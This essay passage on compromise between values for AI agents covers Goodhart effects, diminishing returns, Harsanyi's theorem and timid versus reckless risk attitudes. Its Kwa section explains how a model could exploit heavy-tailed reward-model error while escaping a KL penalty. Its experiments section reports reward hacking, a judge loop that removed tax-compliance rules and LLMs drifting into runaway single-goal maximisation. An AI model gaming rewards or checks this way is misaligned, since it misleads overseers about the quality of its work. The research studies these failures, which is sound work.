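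Maximising the wrong value can still do harm when the true values have no diminishing returns. A commenter on Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* describes a person whose utility is *x* + 2*y*, where *x* + *y* cannot exceed 20. The world starts with *x* at 2 and *y* at 10, for a utility of 22, and the agent maximises *x* because nobody has noticed that *y* matters. Utility rises while there are spare resources, reaching 30 when *x* is 10. After that, each extra unit of *x* displaces a unit of *y*, and utility falls to 20 by the time *y* reaches 0. If *x* had been the more valuable good, with a utility of 2*x* + *y*, the same policy would have raised utility from 14 to 40.

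Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The agent could leave omitted attributes at their current levels, or the person could keep revising the target. Under further assumptions, combining the two leads to the best possible state if each new target covers the attributes where extra resources currently do the most and the least good. But someone would have to know which attributes those are, and a person who could measure all the attributes that well would have little need for an incomplete target.

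### When the person ends up worse off

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth makes that last objection. He also thinks the condition behind the unlimited harm is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

In one of his examples, a person cares equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it started with 2 of each.

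Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in this example, but whether the person ends up worse off depends on the world's starting state. Their theorem shows that utility would fall if the omitted attributes could get bad enough, but not that they can. The condition also excludes any utility function with a lower bound. When Neth replaces the person's utility with an S-shaped function of *x* + *y* that stays between 0 and 1, the condition fails, but the agent still goes wrong as before.

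He proposes two conditions that avoid these problems:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every feasible state that is best for the person, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than today.

Under Minimal Balance, an agent that maximises an incomplete target cannot reach the best state. Under Actual Balance, the same agent eventually makes things worse than if it had done nothing. The world with 3 units of each good satisfies both conditions, while the world with 2 of each satisfies only Minimal Balance.

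Actual Balance suits people with underdefined preferences because it requires only some judgements about which states are better. Someone might have no view about how much freedom a given gain in happiness is worth, yet be sure that a world with no freedom would be worse than today's. By that person's standards, an agent that maximises happiness will eventually do harm.

The result shows how maximising happiness turns out if freedom matters too. It can't settle whether happiness is the only value, because a follower of Sidgwick would deny that a happier world without freedom is worse.

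Neth emphasises that these results concern the long run. An agent that stops early enough might do only good, and he considers a rule of halting once things start to get worse. But harm can take time to appear, and other events can hide it. In unfamiliar cases, the person may also have no settled view about whether things are getting worse.

### When extreme scores are mostly error

Even if nothing is missing from the target, large errors in the scores can mislead an agent. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write each score as *V* + *X*, where *V* is the option's true value and *X* is the error. Their results depend most on how often extreme errors occur. Errors are heavy-tailed if larger ones become rarer more slowly than at any exponential rate. Financial returns are a familiar example. Adult height is light-tailed, and nobody is ten times taller than average.

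Suppose true values follow a standard bell curve, so a value above 10 occurs in about one option in 10^23. If the errors follow a similar curve, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, so that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* from 1 upwards, one option in a hundred has an error above 10. Nearly every option that scores above 10 then does so because of an error, and its true value is close to average.

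Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. When error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, an agent that demands ever higher scores ends up with no more true value than it would get by picking at random. But extreme optimisation of an imperfect target doesn't always lead to disaster. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value keeps rising with the score required.

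The same issue affects a common safeguard in AI training. Developers often train a language model on a learned reward while penalising it for behaving too differently from the original model. Suppose heavy-tailed error in the learned reward gives a few worthless answers a reward of one million. A model that produced one of them once in every thousand answers would raise its average reward by about 1,000. The penalty would be tiny because the other 999 answers could stay the same.

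Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards given by two reward models, systems trained to score a language model's answers. They examined 30,000 random strings of text fragments and 16,000 texts by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the rewards looked light-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger reward model would score unusually highly. If a language model used the best text they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, and it would incur a heavy penalty.

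Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice. If only mediocre options had large errors, for example, those options would get the highest scores, even if the errors were light-tailed and averaged zero at every level of quality.

A compromise with a ceiling on each value offers some protection against huge errors. Suppose one plan mistakenly scores a million for happiness and scores nothing for freedom, while another scores 2 for each. An agent that simply adds the scores chooses the first plan. If it applies *x*/(1 + *x*) to each score before adding, the first plan gets just under 1 and the second gets 1.33. This protection depends on having a second value, because if happiness were the only value, the first plan would still rank first even with a ceiling.

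A ceiling can also be a mistake, though. Kwa and colleagues mention a share-trading agent, for which rare, huge gains and losses matter. If its designers capped the reward, the agent would have no incentive to take these into account.

### Whether a mixture protects

An agent unsure which value function is right could maximise a weighted average of several. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski doubts that this solves the problem. If it is dangerous to optimise hard for a function that is nearly right, he sees no reason an average of several such functions would be safe. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation, but he expects it to fail eventually.

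He points out that a weight sets a rate of exchange between functions and doesn't reserve a share of the resources for each. By his rough analysis, the true function needs more than half the weight to be guaranteed any consideration. Suppose every function scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and the true one has weight *w*. An outcome that the true function scores 1 has a weighted total of at least *w*. An outcome that it scores 0 can total up to 1 − *w*, if all the other functions score it 1. The agent is certain to reject the worst outcome only if *w* is above one half. If *w* is 0.4, the agent could choose an outcome that the true function scores 0, with a total of 0.6, over a compromise that every function scores 0.55.

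Demski thinks real cases would be less bad than this. Functions usually get substantial weight by fitting the same evidence about the person, so they overlap. But he expects them to agree most about familiar options and to differ more about unfamiliar ones. An agent that searches hard enough may find an unfamiliar option that scores extraordinarily high on most of the functions and terribly on one, and the high scores will outweigh the terrible one.

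In the discussion under the essay, he considers an AI that thinks paperclips and staples are equally likely to be the right thing to make. It might look for an object that works as both, but that would probably need more material. Say there is enough material for 1,000 paperclips, 1,000 staples or 400 dual-purpose objects. Making only paperclips has an expected score of 500, against 400 for the dual-purpose objects, so the AI would make no staples.

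A commenter replied that a sensible AI would ask people for clarification before it gave up on a plausible hypothesis. Demski agrees that it would investigate, but only while the answers were worth the effort. It might eventually be left with hypotheses that no available evidence could tell apart. With Armstrong's imagined person, the AI would start in that position, because there is nothing more to learn about the person's potential opinions.

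Armstrong accepts much of this but replies that the threshold of one half applies only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If value is fragile, so that losing a key variable reduces it steeply, he expects limited damage to the true function.

The effect is easy to see with a budget that the agent can divide. Give the true function a weight of 0.4 and let all the others, with a combined weight of 0.6, want the money spent on something else. If every score rises in proportion to spending, the true function gets nothing. If its score instead rises with the square root of the share *x* spent on it, the agent maximises

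0.4√*x* + 0.6(1 − *x*),

which is highest when *x* is one-ninth. So 11% of the budget goes to the true function, which reaches a third of its maximum score. If its score rises with the tenth root of *x*, 5% of the budget is enough for 74% of its maximum. Steeply diminishing returns protect a value because a small amount of spending satisfies most of it, so the other functions lose little by allowing for it.

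This protection works only if the agent can devote a small share of its resources to the true function. If it must choose between an option that scores 0 by the true function and 1 by the rest, and an option that scores the reverse, it still picks the first, by 0.6 to 0.4. Demski therefore isn't sure he wants to rely on assumptions about resources. He would rather look for a guarantee in how the functions are learned, since functions learned from the same evidence should be hard to satisfy separately. He also mentions that a weighted product would never reduce one function to zero to raise the others, though he expects it to have other problems.

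Diminishing returns also determine how much value is lost when the weights are slightly wrong. Suppose a person values friendship and fun equally, and the value of each is the square root of the share of a budget spent on it. An even split is then best. The table shows how much value the person would lose under several mistaken targets.

| What the agent maximises | Friendship | Fun | Loss to the person |
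|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship only | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| Weighted sum of spending, 50.1 and 49.9 | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| Square roots, weights 60 and 40 | 69% | 31% | 2% |
| Square roots, weights 90 and 10 | 99% | 1% | 22% |
| Logarithms, weights 60 and 40 | 60% | 40% | 0.5% |

The weighted sum has almost perfect weights but does as badly as ignoring fun altogether. The compromises tolerate moderate errors in the weights, and the logarithm does well even though its curvature is wrong. A large error still makes the outcome much worse. The opposite mistake, assuming diminishing returns for values that have none, also makes the outcome worse, as the three-value budget showed.

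### Values missing from the list

A compromise among the listed values does not protect a value left off the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result applies to any continuous target that rises with each attribute it includes, such as a weighted sum, a geometric mean or *x*/(1 + *x*), which keeps rising, however slowly, towards its ceiling. If an agent optimises any such target and settles into a final state, the omitted attributes will be at their minimum, no matter how the agent has divided resources among the included ones.

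How much a compromise helps when it omits one of a person's values depends on how those values combine. Suppose someone cares equally about happiness, freedom and beauty, and each contributes the square root of its share of the budget to the total, but the agent doesn't know the person cares about beauty. Splitting the budget between happiness and freedom gives about 82% of the best possible total, while spending it all on happiness gives 58%. But if the values combine as a geometric mean, both choices score zero because neither funds beauty. Neth similarly points out that several measures used together to check an AI's behaviour can all miss the same thing.

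A target that stops rising altogether would avoid the result. An agent that wanted only ten units of each good would have no reason to take resources from anything else once it had them. If the target instead kept rising towards a ceiling it never reached, the agent would always have some reason to take more.

Armstrong's model with 1,005 variables shows that an agent can protect things it isn't sure matter, as long as they are on its list of candidates. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he asks whether an agent can do better than maximise its target when it knows only that the target is flawed. The target is *V*, and *W* is the unknown difference between it and the true value. If the agent considers every possible *W* exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel and it should maximise *V*.

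People usually know a little more than that. They expect maximising the target to turn out worse than some ordinary default policy. A factory that aims for nails but counts straight pieces of metal could produce a huge number of pieces and hardly any nails. The opposite error would mean that the factory's true goal was twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. Once the agent rules out such errors, the remaining errors no longer cancel out, and maximising *V* is no longer the best policy.

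A commenter objected that the agent might then choose a slightly different policy that scores nearly as well on *V* and is just as harmful. The agent knows only that one particular policy is bad, and it can't infer much about the others without knowing more about how the errors are structured. It can therefore learn to distrust its target without knowing what the target is missing, and Armstrong accepts that it would need more information to reach a good outcome.

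### Whether people's values are close enough to each other

The fragility argument is usually about AI systems, but Carlsmith shows that it applies to people too. He traces it to Yudkowsky, who claims that a future without boredom, contact with reality or consciousness would be worth almost nothing, however good it was in other ways. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, a slightly wrong value function correlates with the right one within a limited range of options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger range, where the correlation breaks down. The option that scores highest on the wrong function is then no better, according to the right one, than an option chosen at random.

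This reasoning applies however small the error is and whoever's values contain it. Carlsmith has friends who would happily repeat one perfect experience forever, or live in a machine that simulates a wonderful life. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures would be almost worthless. Classical and negative utilitarians have similar backgrounds and ways of thinking, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians want an empty one. Two classical utilitarians who disagree slightly about what perfect pleasure is might find each other's best universe nearly worthless. Even a person whose values changed slightly after reading a book would become a danger to their former self.

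Carlsmith doesn't accept that last conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do much better with the future than an AI that filled it with paperclips, and he notes that the argument needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. Kwa and colleagues provide part of that account by showing that the correlation stays useful even at very high scores when the error is light-tailed and independent. People may also converge as they reflect on their values, but Carlsmith regards that as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

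Anyone who believes that the differences between people's values are small enough to be safe has to explain why an AI's values couldn't be equally close to ours. If those differences aren't small enough, maximising any one person's values would be dangerous, however accurately the AI had learned them. The problem can arise within a single person, too. Armstrong imagines someone who could become either a total or an average utilitarian, and each of these possible future selves might be appalled by the other's ideal world.

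Some people hope that selfish and partial desires will saturate, so that people who have enough for themselves and their families turn to wider concerns. Carlsmith asks whether designers could make an AI's values saturate too, if saturation would help with differences between people.

### Experiments on AI systems

Early experiments showed that agents exploit flawed targets. In 2016, for example, an agent learned to get a high score in a racing game without completing the course. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the problem systematically in 2023 by optimising language models against learned rewards. As optimisation went on, the learned reward kept rising, but the true quality of the answers first improved and then declined. The gap between the two followed a predictable curve.

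*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later work has found much the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. In one variant, a model settles on a narrow set of safe but unhelpful answers. Kwa and colleagues have proved that true value keeps rising under some kinds of error, so the survey goes too far when it concludes that this decline is structurally guaranteed whenever an agent optimises a simplified target. They suspect that the decline in Gao's experiments occurred because errors and quality were related.

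*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic process that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions and kept the versions that a second AI system, the judge, scored highest. One of the agent's tasks was to flag missing tax clauses. A single wrong label in the data made its correct warnings count as false alarms, so the process removed the tax-compliance rules from the instructions. A separate fault in how the software read the judge's output then caused the process to promote this version over every competing version with a genuine score, and the agent's score rose even though it did its job worse.

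Using the faulty judge once would have produced a wrong number, but repeated optimisation turned the error into a change in the agent's behaviour. These faults were reported in one system, so they don't show how common such faults are, but they do show that optimisation can do damage even when it is far from superhuman.

A compromise needs an agent that can keep several goals in balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can do this over long runs. As Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, they wanted to know whether the runaway optimisation that researchers had feared from older kinds of learning agent was still a concern. They designed four tasks:

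- using a resource sustainably;
- keeping one quantity near a target level;
- keeping several quantities near their target levels;
- balancing several goals that could grow without limit but had diminishing returns.

At each step, the model received the current measurements and its reward as text. Where a quantity had a target level, the reward fell if the quantity was above or below it. The models often did well at first, but in the two tasks with several goals, they sometimes switched to maximising one goal and usually didn't recover. The switch came long before the history of the run filled the context window, and it followed recognisable patterns, so neither lack of memory nor random error seems to explain it.

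Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that language models only appear to balance goals and have an underlying bias towards maximising one. The tests can't establish this, because a model that was just continuing a pattern in its own recent actions would behave similarly. The research also first appeared in early 2025, and current models may behave differently. Still, the models sometimes ended up maximising one goal even though they received rewards with diminishing returns at every step, so specifying a compromise doesn't guarantee that an agent will carry it out.

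## Is a compromise between values coherent?

An agent that faithfully carries out a compromise may still make incoherent choices. For example, it might turn down an option that is better by every value it is trying to serve. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem implies that an agent can avoid this only by adding up its values, with no diminishing returns.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it gives each outcome a number, called a utility, and ranks risky options by their average utility, weighted by probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms behind the theory:

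- **Completeness.** Of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then mixing the same chance of C into both doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

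Harsanyi also assumed ex ante Pareto. Applied to values, this means one option is better than another if its expected score is at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. If each value and the overall ranking satisfy the axioms, and ex ante Pareto holds, the overall score must be a weighted sum of the values' utilities.

Harsanyi applied his theorem to the members of a society. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, apply it to a single agent who is unsure which theory of value is right. The theorem works the same way for one person's values.

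Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little mathematics. We can adapt it by scoring happiness and freedom from 0 at their worst to 1 at their best, and assuming they can occur in any combination. An outcome with both at their worst has an overall score of 0, and one with both at their best has an overall score of 1. Let *w* be the overall score when happiness is at its best and freedom at its worst, and *v* the overall score in the reverse case. We want to find the overall score *x* of an outcome that scores *a* for happiness and *s* for freedom.

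1. Compare two coin tosses. One leads to either this outcome or the worst outcome for both values. The other leads to either *a* for happiness with freedom at its worst, or *s* for freedom with happiness at its worst. Both tosses give happiness an even chance of *a* or 0, and freedom an even chance of *s* or 0. By ex ante Pareto, the tosses are equally good.
2. By the happiness scale, *a* for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *a* of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. If freedom is at its worst throughout, that gamble has an overall score of *aw*. In the same way, *s* for freedom alone has an overall score of *sv*.
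3. The two tosses must therefore have the same average, so ½*x* = ½*aw* + ½*sv*, and *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that combines people's preferences, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. It warns that combining them by any method other than a sum can lead the AI to choose something bad for everyone in the population.

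### A coin toss that is better by both values

An agent might give happiness and freedom a weight of one half each and add the square roots of their scores. It can devote all its resources to happiness, devote them all to freedom, toss a coin between those two options, or split its resources. Splitting wastes a little, so each value scores 0.45 instead of 0.5.

| Option | Expected happiness | Expected freedom | Square root applied to outcomes | Square root applied to expected scores |
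|---|---|---|---|---|
| All happiness | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All freedom | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Certain split | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the agent applies the square root to outcomes, it chooses the split, which scores √0.45, or about 0.67. The toss scores only 0.5, because it always leaves one value at zero. The agent obeys all four axioms, since it ranks options by the expectation of a single number. But if happiness and freedom are themselves linear, so that a 50% chance of 1 is worth exactly 0.5, the toss has a higher expected score by both values, and the agent has violated ex ante Pareto.

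The sacrifice can be much larger than 0.05. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so the agent would choose a guaranteed score of 0.26 on each value over a toss with an expected score of 0.5 on each. With logarithms instead of square roots, it would choose any guaranteed split that left both values above zero over the toss.

A gentler curve makes the sacrifice smaller but doesn't remove it. In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2021) studies prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Its formula has the same shape as a compromise with diminishing returns, with people in place of values. He shows that every function with diminishing returns leads to choices that make this sacrifice, even when only one person is involved. With a square root, for example, a certain 1 ranks above an even chance of 0.5 or 1.6, although the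 gamble averages 1.05.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because however the coin lands, the toss turns out better than the split for one value and worse for the other. Some philosophers therefore accept the Pareto principle when the outcome is certain but reject it when there is risk.

Beckstead and Thomas find it very plausible that an option better than every possible outcome of a gamble is better than the gamble itself. This principle also supports the split, because the agent ranks the split above all happiness and above all freedom, the only two possible outcomes of the coin toss. If the agent tossed the coin, it would know in advance that it would regret doing so. An agent that prefers the split to both extremes, and whose values are linear, therefore has to give up either this principle or ex ante Pareto.

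Mahtani, in *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle*, argues that ex ante Pareto isn't well defined, because its verdict can depend on how we pick out the people involved. The same could be true of values. Both values have a higher expected score under the toss if we describe them as "happiness" and "freedom". But if we describe them as "the value that wins the toss" and "the value that loses it", the loser gets nothing from the toss and 0.45 from the split. This problem seems less serious for a short list of values with obvious names than for a large population, but the second description does capture what worries someone who wants a compromise.

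### Applying the square root to expected scores

An agent can satisfy ex ante Pareto by calculating each value's expected score before taking the square root, which is how Garrabrant's geometric rule handles chance. The toss then scores higher than the split, at √0.5, or about 0.71.

This agent breaks the independence axiom. Suppose devoting everything to freedom would achieve only 0.98. Devoting everything to happiness then scores slightly higher, at 0.500 against 0.495. Now replace each option with an even chance of that option or of devoting everything to happiness. The happiness option is unchanged and still scores 0.500, but the freedom option now scores about 0.70. Mixing the same alternative into both options has reversed their ranking, which the axiom rules out.

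The agent also changes its mind once the coin has landed. All happiness scores only 0.5, so the agent will toss again if it can, and will want to after every later toss. It would give up nearly half its resources for another toss. If each toss used up 1% of what was left, the agent would have only about 37% of its resources after a hundred tosses and would still want to continue.

If the only alternative after the toss is the split, the agent switches to it. Each value then scores 0.45, whereas keeping the result of the toss would have given each an expected score of 0.5. Gustafsson proves that the same thing can happen with any function that has diminishing returns. As in his objection to My Favourite Theory, the agent follows a plan that is worse than another by every value.

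The agent could avoid this by choosing a plan before the toss and sticking to it. Gustafsson doubts that such a plan could have a non-arbitrary starting point. If each agent plans from its own first choice, two agents who act after different results of the same toss can still carry out the worse plan together. Planning from the beginning of time would solve that, but it is unclear what anyone could have expected then, since they might never have existed.

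In an example by the economist Peter Diamond, someone can give an indivisible good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. Under Harsanyi's theorem, all three options are equally good if it doesn't matter which of the two gets the good. Bradley and Stefánsson defend people who prefer the toss in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. They suggest that chances themselves have diminishing value, so a half chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain.

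They also deny that an agent with this preference must be inconsistent over time. The usual argument assumes that only what can still happen should affect a choice. But once Robbie and Bobbie have both had a fair chance, someone who cares about fairness has no reason to toss the coin again.

This defence is good for people but hard to extend to values. Robbie can complain if he never had a chance, but leaving freedom out of a lottery isn't unfair to freedom. A person who wants happiness and freedom in the same life gains nothing from nearly getting freedom.

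### Diminishing returns inside each value

The conflict between the axioms and ex ante Pareto disappears if the values themselves have diminishing returns. Suppose that, judged by happiness alone, an amount *h* is worth √*h*, and that the same holds for freedom. The split is then worth 0.67 by each value, and the toss is worth 0.5. The split is better by both values and by their plain sum, so the agent can choose it and still obey all four axioms and ex ante Pareto.

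The formula and every choice the agent makes are the same as before. The only difference is whether the square root is part of the person's values or the agent adds it to values that are really linear. So the charge of incoherence depends on a claim about the person's values, and that claim needs its own evidence.

Harsanyi's theorem suggests one way to look for the evidence. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk emphasise, it links the right attitude towards unequal shares with the right attitude towards risk. If happiness has no diminishing returns, someone who cares only about happiness should be indifferent between keeping all of it and staking it on double or quits. The philosopher John Broome uses the name Bernoulli's Hypothesis for the general claim that only the expected amount of well-being matters, and he finds it implausible at first sight. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel notes that the theorem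 adds up whatever quantity each individual maximises in expectation, so it supports utilitarianism only if that quantity is welfare.

But this tie also restricts the compromise, because a curve that divides a budget moderately can make an agent extremely cautious about risk. The shares at *r* = 2 looked moderate in the earlier budget example, but with the same curve an agent would refuse an even chance of halving its happiness or multiplying it by a million. At *r* = 1, it would accept the gamble if winning more than doubled its happiness. Someone who likes the shares at *r* = 2 but would take the million-fold gamble can't express both attitudes with one curve.

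### Values that need one another

Diminishing returns within each value don't allow for every kind of compromise. With Armstrong's example values, friendship and fun, one coin toss could lead to a universe with plenty of both or a universe with neither. Another could lead to friendship without fun or fun without friendship. The first step of the proof applies ex ante Pareto, which treats the two tosses as equally good because the odds for each value are the same in both.

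Someone who thinks value is fragile should disagree. If a universe without fun is nearly worthless, the first toss offers an even chance of something wonderful, while the second offers almost nothing. An agent that maximises the expected geometric mean or the expected minimum scores the first toss 0.5 and the second 0, so it breaks ex ante Pareto whatever curve is applied to each value before they are combined. A sum of square roots scores both tosses 0.5.

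One could reasonably reject ex ante Pareto here. Harsanyi justified it on the grounds that moral evaluation should depend only on how individuals fare, not on the interests of a state or culture above them. But friendship and fun aren't separate individuals who can benefit. They may be parts of one good life, and a function that scores each part on its own leaves out any value that comes from having them together.

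The principle is more convincing for rival views of everything that matters, such as total and average utilitarianism. If both views favour an option, it is hard to see what could count against it. So Harsanyi's argument is stronger against a compromise between complete moral theories than against a compromise between the different things that make a life good.

### Preferences with gaps

A person with underdefined preferences already breaks one of the four axioms, completeness. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that rationality doesn't require completeness. The standard worry is that a trader could offer an agent with gaps in its preferences a series of swaps that leave it worse off. The agent can avoid this by never accepting something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. They also think that an AI system may serve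 people more faithfully if it leaves the gaps in their preferences unfilled. An AI that fills them in could steer people towards one outcome before they have formed any preference about it.

Dropping completeness weakens Harsanyi's conclusion only a little. In *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extend the theorem to preferences with gaps and get a set of broadly utilitarian rules instead of a single sum. Suppose the person's values are linear and the weight on happiness could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The certain split scores 0.45 whatever the weight. All happiness scores from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the weight, so neither it nor the split is clearly better. The same is true of all freedom and the split. If those are the only alternatives, the agent may choose the split.

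But the coin toss scores 0.5 under every weight in the range, so it is clearly better than the split. An agent that can choose either extreme can nearly always toss a coin between them. Gaps in a person's preferences therefore don't justify a wasteful compromise, unless the values have diminishing returns or the agent rejects ex ante Pareto.

### How a ceiling affects risk

A compromise that obeys the axioms can still lead to strange choices about large risks. Suppose an agent's bounded value is 99.9% satisfied, a score of 0.999 out of a possible 1, and it can take a gamble with a 99% chance of an improvement and a 1% chance of losing everything. Since no improvement can raise the score above 1, the gamble is worth at most 0.99, which is less than the 0.999 the agent already has. The agent therefore refuses, whether the prize is twice what it has now or a trillion times as much.

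Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of caution timidity and illustrate the choice between it and its opposite with a story. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living any longer.

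Where an agent stops depends on how it scores *x* extra years.

| Score for *x* years | Trades the agent accepts | Chance that its ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| *x*/(1 + *x*) | 3 | 99.7% |
| ln(1 + *x*) | About 1,000 | 37% |
| √*x* or *x* | All 50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

An agent using the logarithm stops trading only because the prizes grow too slowly. If each trade after the first squared the number of years, it would accept them all. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any sure thing and any tiny probability, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Among agents that maximise expected value, those with unbounded values are reckless and those with bounded values are timid. The only alternative to recklessness and timidity is to reject transitivity, so that each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first.

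They argue that timidity is hard to accept even when the gains are far from certain. In one of their cases, a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and if it does, it saves 1,000 lives. A modified version, if it switches on, has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller one by one. Every step looks like an obvious improvement, but an agent that values saving *x* lives at *x*/(1 + *x*) refuses the sixth. It turns down an increase from 100 million lives to a billion because the 1% outcome would save 994 people instead of 995.

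Recklessness has equally serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas consider a gamble with a one in two chance of 2 units of value, a one in four chance of 4, a one in eight chance of 8, and so on without end. Its average value is infinite, so an agent with linear, unbounded values prefers the gamble to every outcome it could produce. This violates the principle that supported the split over the coin toss. They show that any reckless theory must violate either this principle or an even more compelling one, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

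Reckless agents also tend to become obsessed with infinite rewards. Suppose our descendants could use their resources to build a utopia or to research ways of achieving something infinitely good, and were nearly certain that the research would fail. If they were reckless, they would probably spend almost everything on the research, and continue until they were completely certain it would fail.

An agent that maximises only total happiness must also be timid or reckless, so none of this favours one-value maximisation over a compromise. But a plain weighted sum faces a special difficulty, because if even one value in it is unbounded, the whole sum is unbounded, however small that value's weight. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that an agent who obeys the axioms and ex ante Pareto must be reckless if it has any credence in a reckless theory. They count this as a possible reason to reject expected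 utility for moral uncertainty, and note that My Favourite Theory would avoid the problem.

Putting a ceiling on the agent's total score makes the agent timid instead, but violates ex ante Pareto. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Petra Kosonen explains that an agent that converts an unlimited total of well-being into a bounded utility will sometimes choose prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some people.

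An agent could put the ceiling so high that it rarely matters, but it must choose the curve carefully. The curve *x*/(1,000,000 + *x*) is nearly straight for small amounts, so an agent with weights of 0.45 on happiness and 0.40 on freedom would spend everything on happiness until its budget passed about 60,000 units. A better choice is √*x*/(1,000 + √*x*), which behaves much like a square root for small amounts and so still produces a compromise. It reaches 99% of its ceiling only at about ten billion units. Most agents would never reach amounts large enough for the ceiling to make them timid, but a very powerful agent might.

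### Amounts in distant places and the remote past

Diminishing returns cause another problem if they apply to the total amount of a good in the universe. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources to divide between happiness and beauty, with equal weights and the same curve for both. It spends 50 on each. Then astronomers discover that a vanished civilisation in a remote galaxy left behind 60 units of beauty. The agent now spends 80 on happiness and 20 on beauty, which brings the total of each to 80. If the astronomers had found 100 units, it would spend nothing on beauty, although nobody here will ever see what the civilisation made. If the agent's values were linear, the discovery would not change how it divides its resources.

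The effect is strongest near a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could not become trivial just because many wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago.

They also describe a choice that depends on what another galaxy contains. Suppose, for example, that the galaxy is equally likely to hold ten trillion good lives or none. One project would create ten trillion lives here, but has five chances in ten trillion of working, and works only if the galaxy is empty. Another would create a trillion times as many lives, with a trillion times the probability, but works only if the galaxy is full. An agent that scores outcomes by *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the total number of lives, prefers the first project, because its expected gain in score is ten times as large. If the galaxy is full, the score is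 already so close to its maximum of 1 that even 10^25 more lives barely change it.

In another of their cases, the citizens of a utopia are almost sure that history was as good as their own time, but can't rule out that an earlier generation hid a terrible past. They can choose an option that modestly helps everyone alive if the past was good, or one that helps a few people if it was terrible. With a ceiling, helping the few may be better, because there is much room left for improvement only if the past was terrible.

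The obvious reply is to count only what the agent can affect. Beckstead and Thomas mention versions of this idea and cite other philosophers who have found problems with them. Armstrong's robot illustrates one problem. It leaves the left square only because the turns it has already spent there make further turns worth less. If it ignored the past, its next turn on the left would always be worth a full point. It might plan to stay a little longer and then go right, but it would make the same plan on the next turn and never leave.

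An agent that compromises between values over time therefore has to remember some past efforts. It could count only its own, but it would then produce the same things as other agents that did so.

For some goods, it seems right that the value of adding more depends on how much exists far away. Saving a library matters less if another copy of every book exists elsewhere, and people often care more about a species when few members are left. The objection to this dependence is much stronger for poverty relief, because a person's suffering is just as bad however many happy people live in other galaxies.

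For goods of that kind, the diminishing returns could apply within each person's life. A second close friend might add less to someone's life than the first, but the amount wouldn't depend on whether strangers have friends. The agent would score each life with diminishing returns and then add up the scores, so distant lives that a choice didn't affect wouldn't change how the agent ranked its options. But if each good life adds a similar amount, the total grows without limit as the number of people grows, and the agent becomes reckless about creating new people.

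## Do people's own values have diminishing returns?

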